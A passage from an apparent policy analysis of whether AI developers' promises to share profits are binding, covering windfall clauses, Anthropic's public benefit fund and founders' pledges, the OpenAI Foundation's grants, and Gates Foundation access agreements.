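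This is a good argument for letting someone override the trustees, but a weaker one for giving that power to the people the trustees are supposed to check. A court could remove trustees who acted dishonestly or were plainly unfit, as courts already do with other trusts. That would protect Anthropic against the worst trustees without letting the company's leaders remove good ones. It would not protect against honest trustees who made a poor commercial judgement, and shareholders would have to accept that risk for the trust to be independent.

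People who trust the founders will see less need for a change. In an early version of the filing, Anthropic described the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters story that Ya Libnan republished as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). They may well be good stewards, and their control protects the company from investors who care only about returns. But the trust can do little to restrain them if they stop being good stewards but still agree with one another and have their employees' support. Mowshowitz expects the trustees to run Anthropic only once enough founders have left, and the founders' share lapses only after at least five of the seven have gone.

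## How would a windfall clause work, and would it hold?

Even if Anthropic's trustees spent years electing directors who wanted to give something away, a later board could stop giving. A windfall clause is meant to remove that discretion. A company promises by contract, before anyone knows which developer will win, to donate part of its profits if they ever become enormous. EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked it out in detail in *The Windfall Clause* at the University of Oxford, with some of their funding from OpenAI.

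### The schedule

The clause measures a company's annual pre-tax profits against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because a dollar threshold that seems enormous today might be ordinary in a much richer world. O'Keefe and colleagues treat profits of about 1% of gross world product as a windfall, and they offer a schedule of rates only as an illustration. The rates work like tax brackets, so each applies only to the profits inside its bracket.

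Suppose world product is $120 trillion and a developer makes a profit of $3 trillion.

| Profits as a share of world product | In dollars | Rate | Owed on a $3 trillion profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | First $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | Next $1.08 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | Next $10.8 trillion | 20% | $360 billion, on the $1.8 trillion in this bracket |
| Above 10% | Everything over $12 trillion | 50% | $0 |
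| Total | | | $370.8 billion |

The developer gives away about 12% of its profits. Applying the 20% rate to the whole $3 trillion would give $600 billion, which is far too much. For any profit P in the third bracket, with world product G, the payment is:

0.2P − 0.00191G

A developer would owe less on the same profit if AI made the whole economy grow. If gross world product doubled to $240 trillion, a $3 trillion profit would oblige the developer to give only $141.6 billion.

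The 1% bracket raises little money, but it has a legal purpose. A company that has made small payments for several years will find it harder to argue later that it never meant to bind itself. The charity that receives the money also gets practice before the sums become large.

### How far away the thresholds are

Anthropic made an operating loss in the first nine months of 2026, so it would owe nothing. Even if all its third-quarter revenue had been profit, a year at that pace would bring in about $67 billion, a little over half the first threshold. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, writes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's "struggle for profitability".

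Older technology companies are closer to the second bracket. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues found only one company in it, the oil producer Saudi Aramco. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world product. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has probably entered the bracket since then, with profits of more than $130 billion after tax in 2025. Under the schedule, a company that made $160 billion before tax would owe $400 million, a normal amount for a large corporation to give.

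The 20% rate is much further off. A company that keeps 20 cents of each dollar of sales as profit would need annual sales of $6 trillion, equal to 5% of world product, to reach it. A developer could therefore become the most profitable company in history, put many people out of work and still owe only the 1% rate. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this. They designed the clause for an unlikely, extreme future and expected other policies to deal with the rest.

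### Why directors could agree to it

Delaware law lets corporations make charitable gifts, and courts normally defer to directors who think a gift will benefit the company, for example through goodwill. The gift must also be reasonable, and courts have used the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a rough guide. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, shareholders objected to a company's gift to a museum, which one side valued at 7% of net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The court approved it without deciding who was right. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern American case in which a court had struck down a corporate gift.

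Proponents of the windfall clause argue that a court should judge a promise to give away $370.8 billion by its expected cost on the day the directors sign, even though the sum sounds reckless. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at about $100 million. The options eventually earned him more than $5 billion, but nobody could have called them unreasonable pay when they were granted.

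In their example, a company has a 1% chance of making $5 trillion a year from 2060, when it would owe $488 billion a year. After discounting for time and for the 99% chance of owing nothing, they put the cost in 2019 at about $650 million. They reduce each payment by 10% for every year of waiting; the usual method divides by 1.1 for each year and gives about $1.1 billion. The most generous American corporate donor of 2015 gave away about $447 million that year alone, so either figure looks affordable as the total cost of a promise that never expires.

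The calculation depends on windfall profits being unlikely and distant, which some developers no longer believe. If a company in 2026 saw a 10% chance of making $3 trillion a year from 2036, the promise would cost it about $157 billion today at the same 10% discount rate. No court has approved a gift that large. The short early version, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), proposed that companies commit before any of them had a serious prospect of a windfall. It may be too late for the leading developers to do that.

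OpenAI's and Anthropic's directors can justify the clause more easily than Alphabet's, because a public benefit corporation's board can defend it as part of the company's stated public benefit. Alphabet's directors would have to show that the goodwill was worth the price.

Shareholders who wanted to challenge the clause would also have to act quickly. Delaware courts generally allow three years from the date the company signs to claim that directors breached their duties. In *Kahn v. Seaboard Corp.*, a shareholder argued that each payment under a bad contract was a new wrong, but the court disagreed. Someone who bought shares just before the windfall would therefore be too late.

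### What makes it a contract, and who could sue

The chief executive who promised a tenth of profits to a newspaper owed nothing because nobody had given anything in return. A windfall clause avoids this problem by adding a second party, which O'Keefe and colleagues call the distributor, to receive and spend the money. In return, the distributor can promise to set up charitable programmes and publicise the company's generosity, which is enough consideration for an ordinary contract.

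Even if the distributor promised nothing in return, some courts would enforce the clause as a written pledge to a charity. California and New York normally require the charity to have relied on the pledge, but a distributor that had hired staff and prepared to spend the money could show reliance.

The distributor would have the right to sue, which is a real improvement on the OpenAI Charter. It would have a definite sum to claim, a strong reason to claim it and no need to prove that humanity had been harmed. The farmer in Malawi would have no claim against the company, and whether she could sue the distributor would depend on the distributor's legal form. In one design, every living person is an equal beneficiary of a trust, so she might be able to sue the trustees, although she cannot sue the OpenAI Foundation. But O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether anyone could run a trust with eight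 billion beneficiaries.

A charity could also give a watchdog the right to sue its managers for misusing the money, which would reduce the public's dependence on a busy attorney general. O'Keefe and colleagues take this idea from the law professor Geoffrey Manne, who calls such watchdogs "contract plaintiffs".

### New boards, mergers and bankruptcy

The contract would still bind the company after a change of directors. But a new board could ask the distributor to cancel the clause, and the two parties can always end the contract if both agree. A distributor run by the chief executive's friends might consent. If the distributor is a charity, its claim to the money is a charitable asset, as was the OpenAI nonprofit's claim to profits above the caps, and an attorney general could object if the charity gave up the claim for too little.

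In a Delaware merger, the surviving company takes over the debts and duties of the one that disappears. But a buyer can purchase the developer's shares and keep it as a subsidiary. The subsidiary still owes its donations, but the parent, which never signed the clause, can arrange to earn the profits itself. To prevent this, the clause would have to forbid a sale of control unless the buyer signed too.

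Bankruptcy is more dangerous to the clause, because a developer could easily fail in the years before a windfall. American bankruptcy law usually lets a failed company abandon a contract under which both sides still have duties. The distributor could then claim damages for the lost donations, alongside other unpaid creditors, but a judge would probably value that claim at very little because the donations might never have come due. Another company could buy the failed developer's models free of most claims against them and then make the windfall itself.

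A court might also stop the payments. A shareholder could argue, despite the time limit, that handing over hundreds of billions of dollars breaches the directors' duties. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts rarely take contractual rights away from an innocent third party. In 2012 a Delaware judge thought that shareholders challenging the sale of El Paso, a pipeline company, would probably win, but he refused to rewrite the deal because the buyer had never agreed to the new terms. In *Revlon*, by contrast, the court blocked a contract with a friendly bidder that had helped the directors shut out a rival. The distributor is therefore safer if it really is independent of the company's managers.

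### Could the company move its profits elsewhere?

A company that owes $370.8 billion a year can afford to spend billions trying to avoid paying. The obvious way is to book its profits in a subsidiary, as multinationals do to avoid tax. O'Keefe and colleagues would block this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of the whole group. The company also could not pay everything out to shareholders first, because a Delaware corporation must allow for its debts before it pays a dividend.

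A developer could also sell its technology to a company that hasn't signed the clause. The clause's proponents reply that the sale price counts as profit, so the developer would still owe a share of it, and that selling for less than the technology's full value would be bad business. This is convincing if the developer sells after the windfall has begun, but much weaker if it sells earlier. Suppose a buyer pays $1 trillion for a model that might one day earn $3 trillion a year. Even if the whole price is profit, the seller owes 1% of $880 billion, or $8.8 billion, and the buyer owes nothing on what the model later earns. The buyer might pay extra for technology that is free of the clause.

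*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's essay about English law, finds the same gap. An English court will not order a company to break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. It could award damages to the distributor instead, but only for losses that were more than "remote speculation", and before a windfall a judge may well think profits of 1% of world product too speculative. Breaking the contract will therefore often be cheaper for the developer than making the promised payment, because it might never have to pay damages. The problem is less serious once the company has reported the profits, because the debt can then be calculated.

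The essay recommends, among other things, that the company promise shares instead of cash. English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique than to pay money, and they regard some shares as unique. If the distributor received the shares at the start, it would also get part of the price of an early sale, whatever the buyer went on to earn. But the company would then have to give up something now, and the main attraction of the clause is that it costs almost nothing until the company is rich.

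### Would signing weaken a company in the race?

A promise to give away part of the largest possible profits gives investors less reason to fund a company. O'Keefe and colleagues think the effect on innovation would be small, because such profits are a small part of what investors expect, and a company in the third bracket keeps 80 cents of each extra dollar before tax. They add that less innovation might be acceptable if the public bears many of its risks.

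They take the signer's competitive disadvantage more seriously, because a careful company that signed could lose investors to a careless one that hadn't. They suggest the company could pledge shares and sell new investors a separate class with a prior claim on profits. New investors would then lose little, but the distributor would be paid after them.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used a mathematical model of a race to argue that signing can be in a company's own interest. Each developer chooses a level of safety, which equals the chance of avoiding a disaster if that developer wins. More safety slows the developer down. "Enmity", e, measures how bad a rival's victory would be for a developer, from 0 (no worse than its own victory) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If all the developers know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead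 by Δ, the winner's chance of avoiding disaster is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

Now the winner must donate a share τ of the prize, and d measures how much the developers dislike the causes that receive it, on the same scale as e. The race proceeds as if enmity were only:

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the chance of avoiding disaster is 25% without a clause. If the winner must donate half the prize to causes that the developers mostly like (d = 0.2), enmity falls to about 0.44 and the chance rises to 45%, because developers take fewer risks to win when losing is less painful. Bova and colleagues found that companies would often gain by joining, especially when the race was dangerous.

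One proposed remedy for companies holding back is to have the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that nobody suffers for signing first. But if one developer anywhere in the world refused, none of the promises would take effect. The model also depends on the winner keeping its word, which is the point most in doubt.

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* makes the opposite prediction. A chief executive who owns 10% of a company can normally spend a tenth of its profits as they like. If the company donates half its profits and the chief executive chooses the causes, they keep 5% for themselves and control another 50%. This makes winning more attractive, and the donations don't reassure a rival who hates the winner's politics. This is a good argument against letting managers choose the recipients, but a weaker one against the original proposal, in which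 the money goes to a separate body. The post recommends naming the recipients in advance, and if all developers named the same ones, the winner's politics would matter much less.

### What if the government takes the money first?

No private contract can stop a state from taxing or nationalising a company. O'Keefe and colleagues hope that signing a windfall clause would make this less likely, because voters resent a company less if it shares its gains, and foreign governments would object if one country seized money promised to the world. They mention a precedent from the Belgian Congo, where the mining company Union Minière made so much from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that it worried about nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare, but the governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of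 the profits.

The clause could also conflict with taxes. The schedule uses profits before tax, so a developer in the top bracket would owe the distributor 50 cents of each extra dollar. If a government had also raised its tax rate to 60% and allowed little deduction for gifts, the company would pay out about $1.10 for every extra dollar it earned. Measuring profits after tax would fix this, but a government could then reduce the donations by raising its tax. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting an independent body decide when a fair and global tax should replace the clause.

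A government that taxed the windfall heavily might well help its own citizens better than a charity would, and voters could remove it if it didn't. But the farmer can't vote in that country. For people outside the developer's home country, a tax is no substitute for the clause, and they would lose out if a tax replaced it.

### Who would spend the money?

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three kinds of distributor without choosing between them. The first is a fund in which experts in fields such as public health make grants wherever they would do the most good. Several managers living in different countries would have to approve each grant. The second is a trust for everyone alive. The third is a group of teams that apply AI to the United Nations' development goals, under a board that might include governments, AI companies and elected representatives.

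The choice matters greatly to the farmer. Splitting $370.8 billion equally among everyone alive would give each person about $45 a year. Splitting it among the poorest 800 million people would give each more than $460, a large sum in Malawi, where annual output per person is well under $1,000. The expert fund might prefer malaria prevention, which the charity evaluator GiveWell has rated as more cost-effective than cash, but then the experts would decide what she needed. A clause requiring only that the money "benefit humanity" would not specify who receives it, whether they receive cash or services, or who decides.

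### The Windfall Trust and public wealth funds

The trust for everyone alive has become a separate project. In an early talk at the Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* event, the researcher Anna Yelizarova described a body that would hold assets for all of humanity, pay a basic income to the poorest first, and gradually raise the minimum. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, worked on the design and was turning it into an independent organisation by late 2024. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova has since argued for a global dividend system.

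The organisation now called the Windfall Trust helps governments and institutions prepare for economic disruption from AI, according to *Adrian Brown*, Bloomberg CityLab's profile of its chief executive. It also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on a survey, described in the project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, that asked 1,041 people in 64 countries what economic future they want from AI. This work is useful preparation for a global fund, but the trust still has no windfall to distribute, and no known contract would give it one.

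Companies and politicians have shown more interest in national funds. On 6 April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund among its policies for the arrival of superintelligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* reports that the fund would give "every citizen" a stake, including people with no investments. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "early and exploratory", so they are no more binding than the company's Charter.

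The proposal became more specific over the summer. In June President Trump said that the government might take stakes in AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI would donate shares and that Anthropic was "sitting it out". By July OpenAI had reportedly offered between 1% and 5% of its equity, after more than a year of talks with the White House, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Altman also suggested that every leading AI company should give 5%, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would give the public 50% of the major AI companies, a portfolio worth about $7 trillion, according to Cameron (2026), who opposes the whole idea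 in *Silicon Valley Socialism*.

At a valuation of $852 billion, 5% of OpenAI is worth about $43 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. Unlike a windfall clause, the shares would have value immediately and earn part of ordinary profits, and the government could keep them if OpenAI later sold its technology. With world product at $120 trillion, the clause's schedule would yield more than a 5% share of profits only once profits passed about $1.5 trillion a year. At $3 trillion, the clause would yield $370.8 billion and the 5% share $150 billion.

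The larger difference is that a fund for American citizens gives nothing to anyone in Malawi, so it would not fulfil a promise to all of humanity even if Congress created it. It would also give the government a financial interest in the companies it regulates. Zuckerman suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation and Chinese competition, and a government that profits from OpenAI's growth might hesitate to slow it down.

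### Has any developer signed?

No frontier developer is known to have signed a binding windfall clause. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* reported no known example in 2023 of a company that had set up a binding trust for the purpose, and none has announced one since. OpenAI's profit cap came closest, but it limited each investor's return instead of taking a share of all large profits, and OpenAI abolished it by agreement. Anthropic's pledge of stock commits a fixed stake rather than an amount that grows with its profits.

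Google kept an earlier promise of this kind without a contract. When it prepared to sell shares to the public in 2004, it said it intended to give about 1% of its equity and profits to charitable work, and it followed through the next year, as O'Keefe and colleagues note. But 1% is a small share, and the schedule would eventually require twenty or fifty times that rate.

O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw why the leading developers might not sign. The more likely a company thinks it is to make a windfall, the more it expects the clause to cost, so the companies whose signatures matter most have the strongest reason to refuse. They wrote in 2020 that "the clock is ticking". Since then OpenAI and Anthropic have taken on investors at prices based on very large expected profits, and if the companies signed now, those investors would have to give up part of what they paid for.

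## How much money has been committed, and to whom?

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised large sums that don't depend on a windfall, though no developer has signed a windfall clause. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend $25 billion. Anthropic has set aside shares for public benefit, and its founders have pledged to give away some of their own. At the public offering price of $83 a share, the company's shares are worth about $70 billion and the founders' about $112 billion. Charities have received only a small part of this so far, and nobody could sue for most of the rest.

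### When a charity can collect on a pledge

A charity can sue for a promised donation if the promise is part of a bargain. In 1921 Mary Yates Johnston promised Allegheny College $5,000, payable after her death, for a memorial fund in her name. She paid $1,000 early and later changed her mind. New York's highest court ruled in 1927 that her estate owed the rest, because the college had taken on a duty to maintain the memorial when it accepted the first payment.

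Without a bargain, the charity usually has to show that it relied on the promise. A dying man in Massachusetts told his synagogue he would give it $25,000, and the congregation put the money in its budget. The state's highest court held in 1989 that budgeting for a gift was not reliance, so the synagogue got nothing. Iowa's Supreme Court, by contrast, made a telephone company pay a college the $15,000 it had pledged in a letter. That 1974 ruling did not consider whether the college had relied on the pledge.

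All three cases involved a named charity and a fixed sum. Someone who announces a plan to give away most of their fortune has promised nothing to any particular charity, so no charity can sue to enforce the plan, even in Iowa.

A completed gift is much more secure than a pledge. A gift is complete when the donor, intending to give the property up, hands it over and the charity accepts it. The charity then owns it, and the donor can't reclaim it just because they regret giving it. The charity's directors can't simply return it either, because it has become a charitable asset under the attorney general's supervision. But a donor can reserve a right to take the gift back if the charity breaks a condition, and a court can undo a gift made to keep money from creditors.

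### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

The $25 billion plan for health and AI resilience is an announcement that Taylor published on the day the restructuring closed. It includes no recipients or schedule, and no hospital or laboratory could sue for a share of the money.

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, already owns the stake in OpenAI that will fund its $25 billion commitment. It could take fifty years to spend the money, or spend it on different causes within its mission, but it couldn't lawfully give it to investors.

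Little in the law requires the OpenAI Foundation to give its money away quickly. American private foundations must pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year, which would be about $7 billion on the $140 billion of equity the Foundation held at the end of 2025. But the Foundation has filed its tax returns as a public charity, a category with no such minimum.

The OpenAI Foundation's giving has grown quickly. 理财随手记's *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (2026), an AI-written article based on public information on the Chinese site Sina Finance, puts its grants at about $7.6 million in 2024 and $41 million in 2025. In eight months of 2026, it approved about $1 billion and paid out several hundred million. At that rate, it would take almost 17 years to approve $25 billion in grants.

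A board's vote to approve a grant is an internal decision that the board can reverse. Once the Foundation signs a grant agreement, a recipient that meets the conditions can normally enforce it. There is no public figure for how much of the approved but unpaid money is covered by signed agreements.

The OpenAI Foundation chooses the recipients. It says it now runs a third programme, Civil Society and Philanthropy, alongside Taylor's two areas. It is unclear whether that programme's grants count toward the $25 billion.

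### Anthropic's public benefit fund

Anthropic announced its fund on 18 October 2026 and promised the fund 5% of its shares, subject to shareholders' approval. Anthropic had transferred the shares by the time it filed its final prospectus on 19 November, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026), a Japanese report on the filing. The fund received 846,840,960 shares, worth $70.3 billion at the offer price.

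The fund receiving the 5% is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. Unless the LLC's rules prevent it, Anthropic could have the fund return the shares, or close the fund. The shares become charitable assets only when the fund gives them to a charity, so until then no attorney general supervises them as a charity's property. Anthropic has promised to publish details of the fund's governance in the coming months, which could include a rule against taking the shares back.

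*Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic chose an LLC over a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving, such as large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to "specific populations". Its example of such a population is workers whose jobs AI disrupts, a problem to which Anthropic has already committed $200 million. This argument is reasonable, because a charity would struggle to justify payments to laid-off programmers who aren't poor. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan chose an LLC for their philanthropy in 2015, partly for the same flexibility. The drawback is that the public has to trust the LLC's owner. Anthropic has promised that none of the fund's Anthropic stock will pay for lobbying or political donations in any country.

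For now, Anthropic's board decides what the fund gives away. Once the board has approved rules for the fund, four people will take over: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, their co-founder Jack Clark, and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Shah, the only one who isn't a founder, also runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. It is an obvious candidate for a grant, so he would have to recuse himself from any decision about it.

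The board may add up to 2% of Anthropic's outstanding shares to the fund when the share price passes $124.50, which is 50% above the offer price. The next milestone is $186.75, and each later one is also 50% higher than the one before. To meet a milestone, the price has to close above it on at least 90 of the latest 120 trading days, and the average price over the last ten days must be above it too. By the third milestone, at about $280, the board could have raised the fund's stake to about 11%, ignoring dilution. The board decides separately at each milestone and may choose to add nothing.

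The fund's shares are Class N, which normally carry no vote. They generally become voting Class A shares when an unrelated third party receives them, so a charity that received some would gain a small share of the vote at Anthropic. It might not keep that vote, since Rijo found that two charities have already assigned theirs to Dario Amodei. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, votes its own shares.

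### The founders' 80% and the employees' match

Anthropic's seven co-founders each pledged, when they set up the company, to give away 80% of their shares. At the offer price, the pledges are worth $112 billion, more than the fund and the OpenAI Foundation's plan combined. They are also the weakest of the promises in law. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) takes its title from Anthropic's description of the pledges in its filing. The founders have not fixed when they will give, how much or to whom, and all three may depend on their taxes and the state of the market. They have named no charity that could claim to have relied on the pledges.

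That wording also protects Anthropic from its investors. Someone who bought shares because the founders were generous would have weak grounds for complaint if the founders kept the money, since Anthropic warned in the prospectus that they might.

Each founder could make part of the pledge binding within days by transferring shares to a charity, and some may already have given shares away. Those who haven't may still be sincere, because waiting can make sense for a donor who doesn't yet know which causes will matter most.

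The employee scheme is much less well known, but more of its money seems to have been transferred. Employees pledge some of their shares to charity, and Anthropic issues new shares to match them. About half the staff take part, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Canelakes puts the match at up to three shares for every one pledged, while 日本時事新聞 describes an equal match, so the terms may differ between employees.

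Anthropic issued 30.6 million matching shares in the first three months of 2026 and another 28 million after September, worth about $4.9 billion in total at the offer price. If the shares went straight to charities, as seems likely, they are completed gifts worth far more than the OpenAI Foundation has paid out. The scheme cost Anthropic $2.1 billion in the first nine months of the year, about 6% of its operating expenses. In *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg describes the expense as an early sign of how much money nonprofits are about to receive and how much it will cost investors.

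The donation match is also the Anthropic promise most likely to be a contract. Rijo lists a donation-matching document among the material contracts attached to the prospectus. An employee who gives up shares on the understanding that the company will match them has also given something in return for the promise. Press reports do not show how many shares Anthropic still owes.

Anthropic expects about 20% of its shares to go to the public good. The fund accounts for 5% and the founders' pledges for about 8%, which would leave roughly 7%, or close to $100 billion, for the employees' pledges and the match. The matching shares issued in 2026 are a small fraction of that amount.

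### Paid, owed or announced

| Commitment | Form it takes | Value | Who chooses recipients | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation grants already paid | Payments to nonprofits | Several hundred million dollars in 2026 | The Foundation | Transferred |
| OpenAI Foundation grants approved but unpaid | Board approvals and grant agreements | The rest of about $1 billion | The Foundation | Owed where there is a signed agreement |
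| Rest of the $25 billion | Announcement of 28 October 2025 | About $24 billion | The Foundation | Announced, though a charity already owns the shares behind it |
| Anthropic's matching shares issued in 2026 | New shares | $4.9 billion at $83 | Probably the employees | Probably transferred |
| Anthropic's future matching shares | Company scheme, probably a contract | No published figure | Probably the employees | Probably owed in part |
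| Anthropic's fund | Shares moved to a subsidiary by 19 November 2026 | $70.3 billion at $83 | The board, later four named people | Set aside inside the company |
| Additions to the fund | Plan approved by the board | Up to 2% of shares at each milestone | The same | Announced |
| Founders' 80% | Personal statements | $112 billion at $83 | Each founder | Announced |

The two largest rows, the fund and the founders' pledges, total about $182 billion, and no charity has a legal claim to any of it. By comparison, the OpenAI Foundation's promise is vague, but the money behind it can't go back to the company.

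### Whom the grants reach

There is no published breakdown of the OpenAI Foundation's grants by country. Five programmes with known amounts give a partial picture.

| Programme | Announced | Amount | Where it is meant to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People-First AI Fund, first round | December 2025 | $40.5 million | United States |
| Weather forecasts for farmers | September 2026 | $60 million | South and Southeast Asia, East Africa |
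| Public Data for Health | September 2026 | More than $125 million | Researchers anywhere |
| People-First AI Fund, second round | October 2026 | $50 million | United States |
| City services, with the Rockefeller Foundation | 2026 | $50 million | Cities that apply through a global call |

Only the $60 million for forecasts is specifically for people in poorer countries. That is about 18% of the total in the table and 6% of the roughly $1 billion that the Foundation approved in eight months of 2026. The true share could be higher or lower, because the table omits programmes such as AI for Alzheimer's.

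In 2025 almost all the money went to American groups. The second round of the People-First AI Fund supports 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C. (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Some of them help people find housing or claim disability benefits. Many of those people presumably couldn't afford a ChatGPT subscription, though nobody has counted how many of the people the fund helps are poor. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients may use any company's AI or none, so the fund is not a subsidy for OpenAI's products.

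The health data could eventually help far more people than the other programmes. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) argue in *Public Data for Health* that some datasets of great public value never get made because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. One of the projects they fund will test whether AI can predict how the body absorbs a drug. If this work leads to cheaper medicines, people in Malawi might benefit, but only after someone has developed the medicines and a health service there can afford them.

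The forecasting grant could reach the farmer in Malawi much sooner. Six organisations aim to help governments deliver weather and crop disease forecasts to 100 million small farmers within three years, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026). The grant works out to 60 cents per farmer. Many of the forecasts would arrive as text or voice messages, so a basic phone would be enough. The farmer in Malawi may not get one, because the programme covers East Africa and aid agencies often class Malawi as part of southern Africa.

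Money for people in poor countries doesn't necessarily go to organisations there. Three of the six grants go to American universities: Chicago, Berkeley and Notre Dame. Notre Dame's share is $10 million for a group called AIM for Scale (Toler, *AIM for Scale receives $10 million to bring AI-powered weather services*). This is fine if the forecasts reach farmers, but counting grants by the recipient's address would make the programme look mostly American.

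Ian Scoones, a researcher on African farming, doubts that better forecasts will do what the Foundation hopes. In *Can AI models help farmers in the face of uncertainty?* (2026), he argues that more information doesn't always improve prediction, that local weather remains hard to forecast, and that farmers will still have to rely on judgement. The Foundation cites three randomised trials in which farmers who received forecasts changed what they planted and spent, and sometimes earned more. Those trials are better evidence than a general suspicion of technology, but at least two took place in India, so Scoones's doubts carry more weight for East Africa.

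Anthropic's giving is harder to trace because no grants from its fund are publicly known, and no public figures show where its employees' donations and the matching shares have gone. If the fund concentrates on workers who lose their jobs to AI, most of its early spending could go to rich countries, where companies are adopting the technology fastest. Paying "specific populations" could also mean sending cash to farmers in Malawi, and nothing published so far indicates which the fund will choose.

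### Charity that depends on a share price

Both companies argue that giving shares lets the public benefit as the companies grow. Taylor wrote that the more OpenAI succeeds, the more the Foundation will have for philanthropy. Anthropic's milestones can also raise the fund's percentage, in addition to its value. Anthropic contrasts this with the common practice of giving chief executives more stock as the company grows.

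The value of the founders' 80% pledge rises with the share price, unlike a fixed promise of $80 billion. In late October, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the pledge at the last private share price. Within a month, the offer price had raised that value by more than $30 billion, although nobody had pledged more shares.

The fund also loses value when the share price falls. Anthropic closed at $88.91 on Friday 20 November (Zinner) and at $87.64 the following Monday (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*). That ordinary dip cut the fund's value by about $1.1 billion, roughly what the OpenAI Foundation approved in eight months. A clinic that relies on such a fund can't adjust its nurses' pay to match the share price. The Packard Foundation held most of its wealth in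 the technology company Hewlett-Packard and a related firm. Its assets fell from about $13 billion in 1999 to less than $5 billion three years later, and it had to cut grants and staff.

The usual remedy is to sell the shares gradually and buy a mixture of other investments, as the Ford Foundation did with its Ford stock. Anthropic's fund would need a long time to do this, because it holds three quarters as many shares as Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold in the public offering. The founders have pledged more shares than that offering contained. Anthropic has warned investors that sales by charities could push the price down, which would also reduce the value of the other charities' shares.

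Whether shares are a good way to fund charity depends partly on what kind of harm AI causes. If AI puts millions of people out of work, AI developers will probably be very profitable, so the money would be there when people needed it. But if an AI model causes a catastrophe, the developers' shares might collapse when the world needed money to recover. The OpenAI Foundation's spending on resilience is most exposed to this risk, so the foundation has most reason to pay for that work early, or to sell shares now to fund it.

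Share-based giving can also affect recipients' judgement. A safety group that holds Anthropic stock loses money if it persuades a government to delay Anthropic's next model. The group could avoid this conflict by selling its shares at once, but if it hopes for another grant next year, it still has a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic.

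## Which legal designs do oblige a company to serve people who cannot pay?

Drug companies that take money from the Gates Foundation make a more specific promise than OpenAI or Anthropic has made. They agree to supply particular products to poor countries at affordable prices, and the foundation can sue them if they don't. Other legal designs also commit a company's money or products to the public, with mixed results.

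### The Gates Foundation's access agreements

The Gates Foundation's *Global Access Statement* requires recipients to promptly share what they learn and to make the products the foundation funds available at an affordable price to the people it wants to help. In global health, that means those most in need in developing countries.

Immunocore's *Amended & Restated Global Access Commitments Agreement* (2020) is one example. Immunocore is a British company best known for cancer drugs. The Gates Foundation agreed to invest up to $40 million in it, starting with $25 million in 2017, and Immunocore agreed to use its technology against HIV and tuberculosis. If the work produces a drug, the company must make "diligent efforts" to supply it affordably in 73 listed countries, including Malawi. The price may cover an agreed amount, which the public version of the agreement leaves out.

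If Immunocore seriously breaches the agreement and doesn't fix the problem in time, the foundation can make it buy back the foundation's shares or find another buyer. The price is the higher of the market value and the original price plus interest. The interest rate is confidential, but at 8% a year the foundation would be owed about $36.7 million on its first $25 million after five years, even if the shares had become worthless. Until Immunocore completes the sale, it generally can't pay dividends without the foundation's consent.

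The foundation can also use a free licence to make the drugs, or have someone else make them, for people in the listed countries if Immunocore fails to fix a serious breach, goes bankrupt, or refuses to continue a project that the foundation is willing to fund. Both sides agreed that a court could order the company to keep its promises instead of just paying damages. Anyone who buys Immunocore must also sign the agreement, which closes one of the gaps in a windfall clause.

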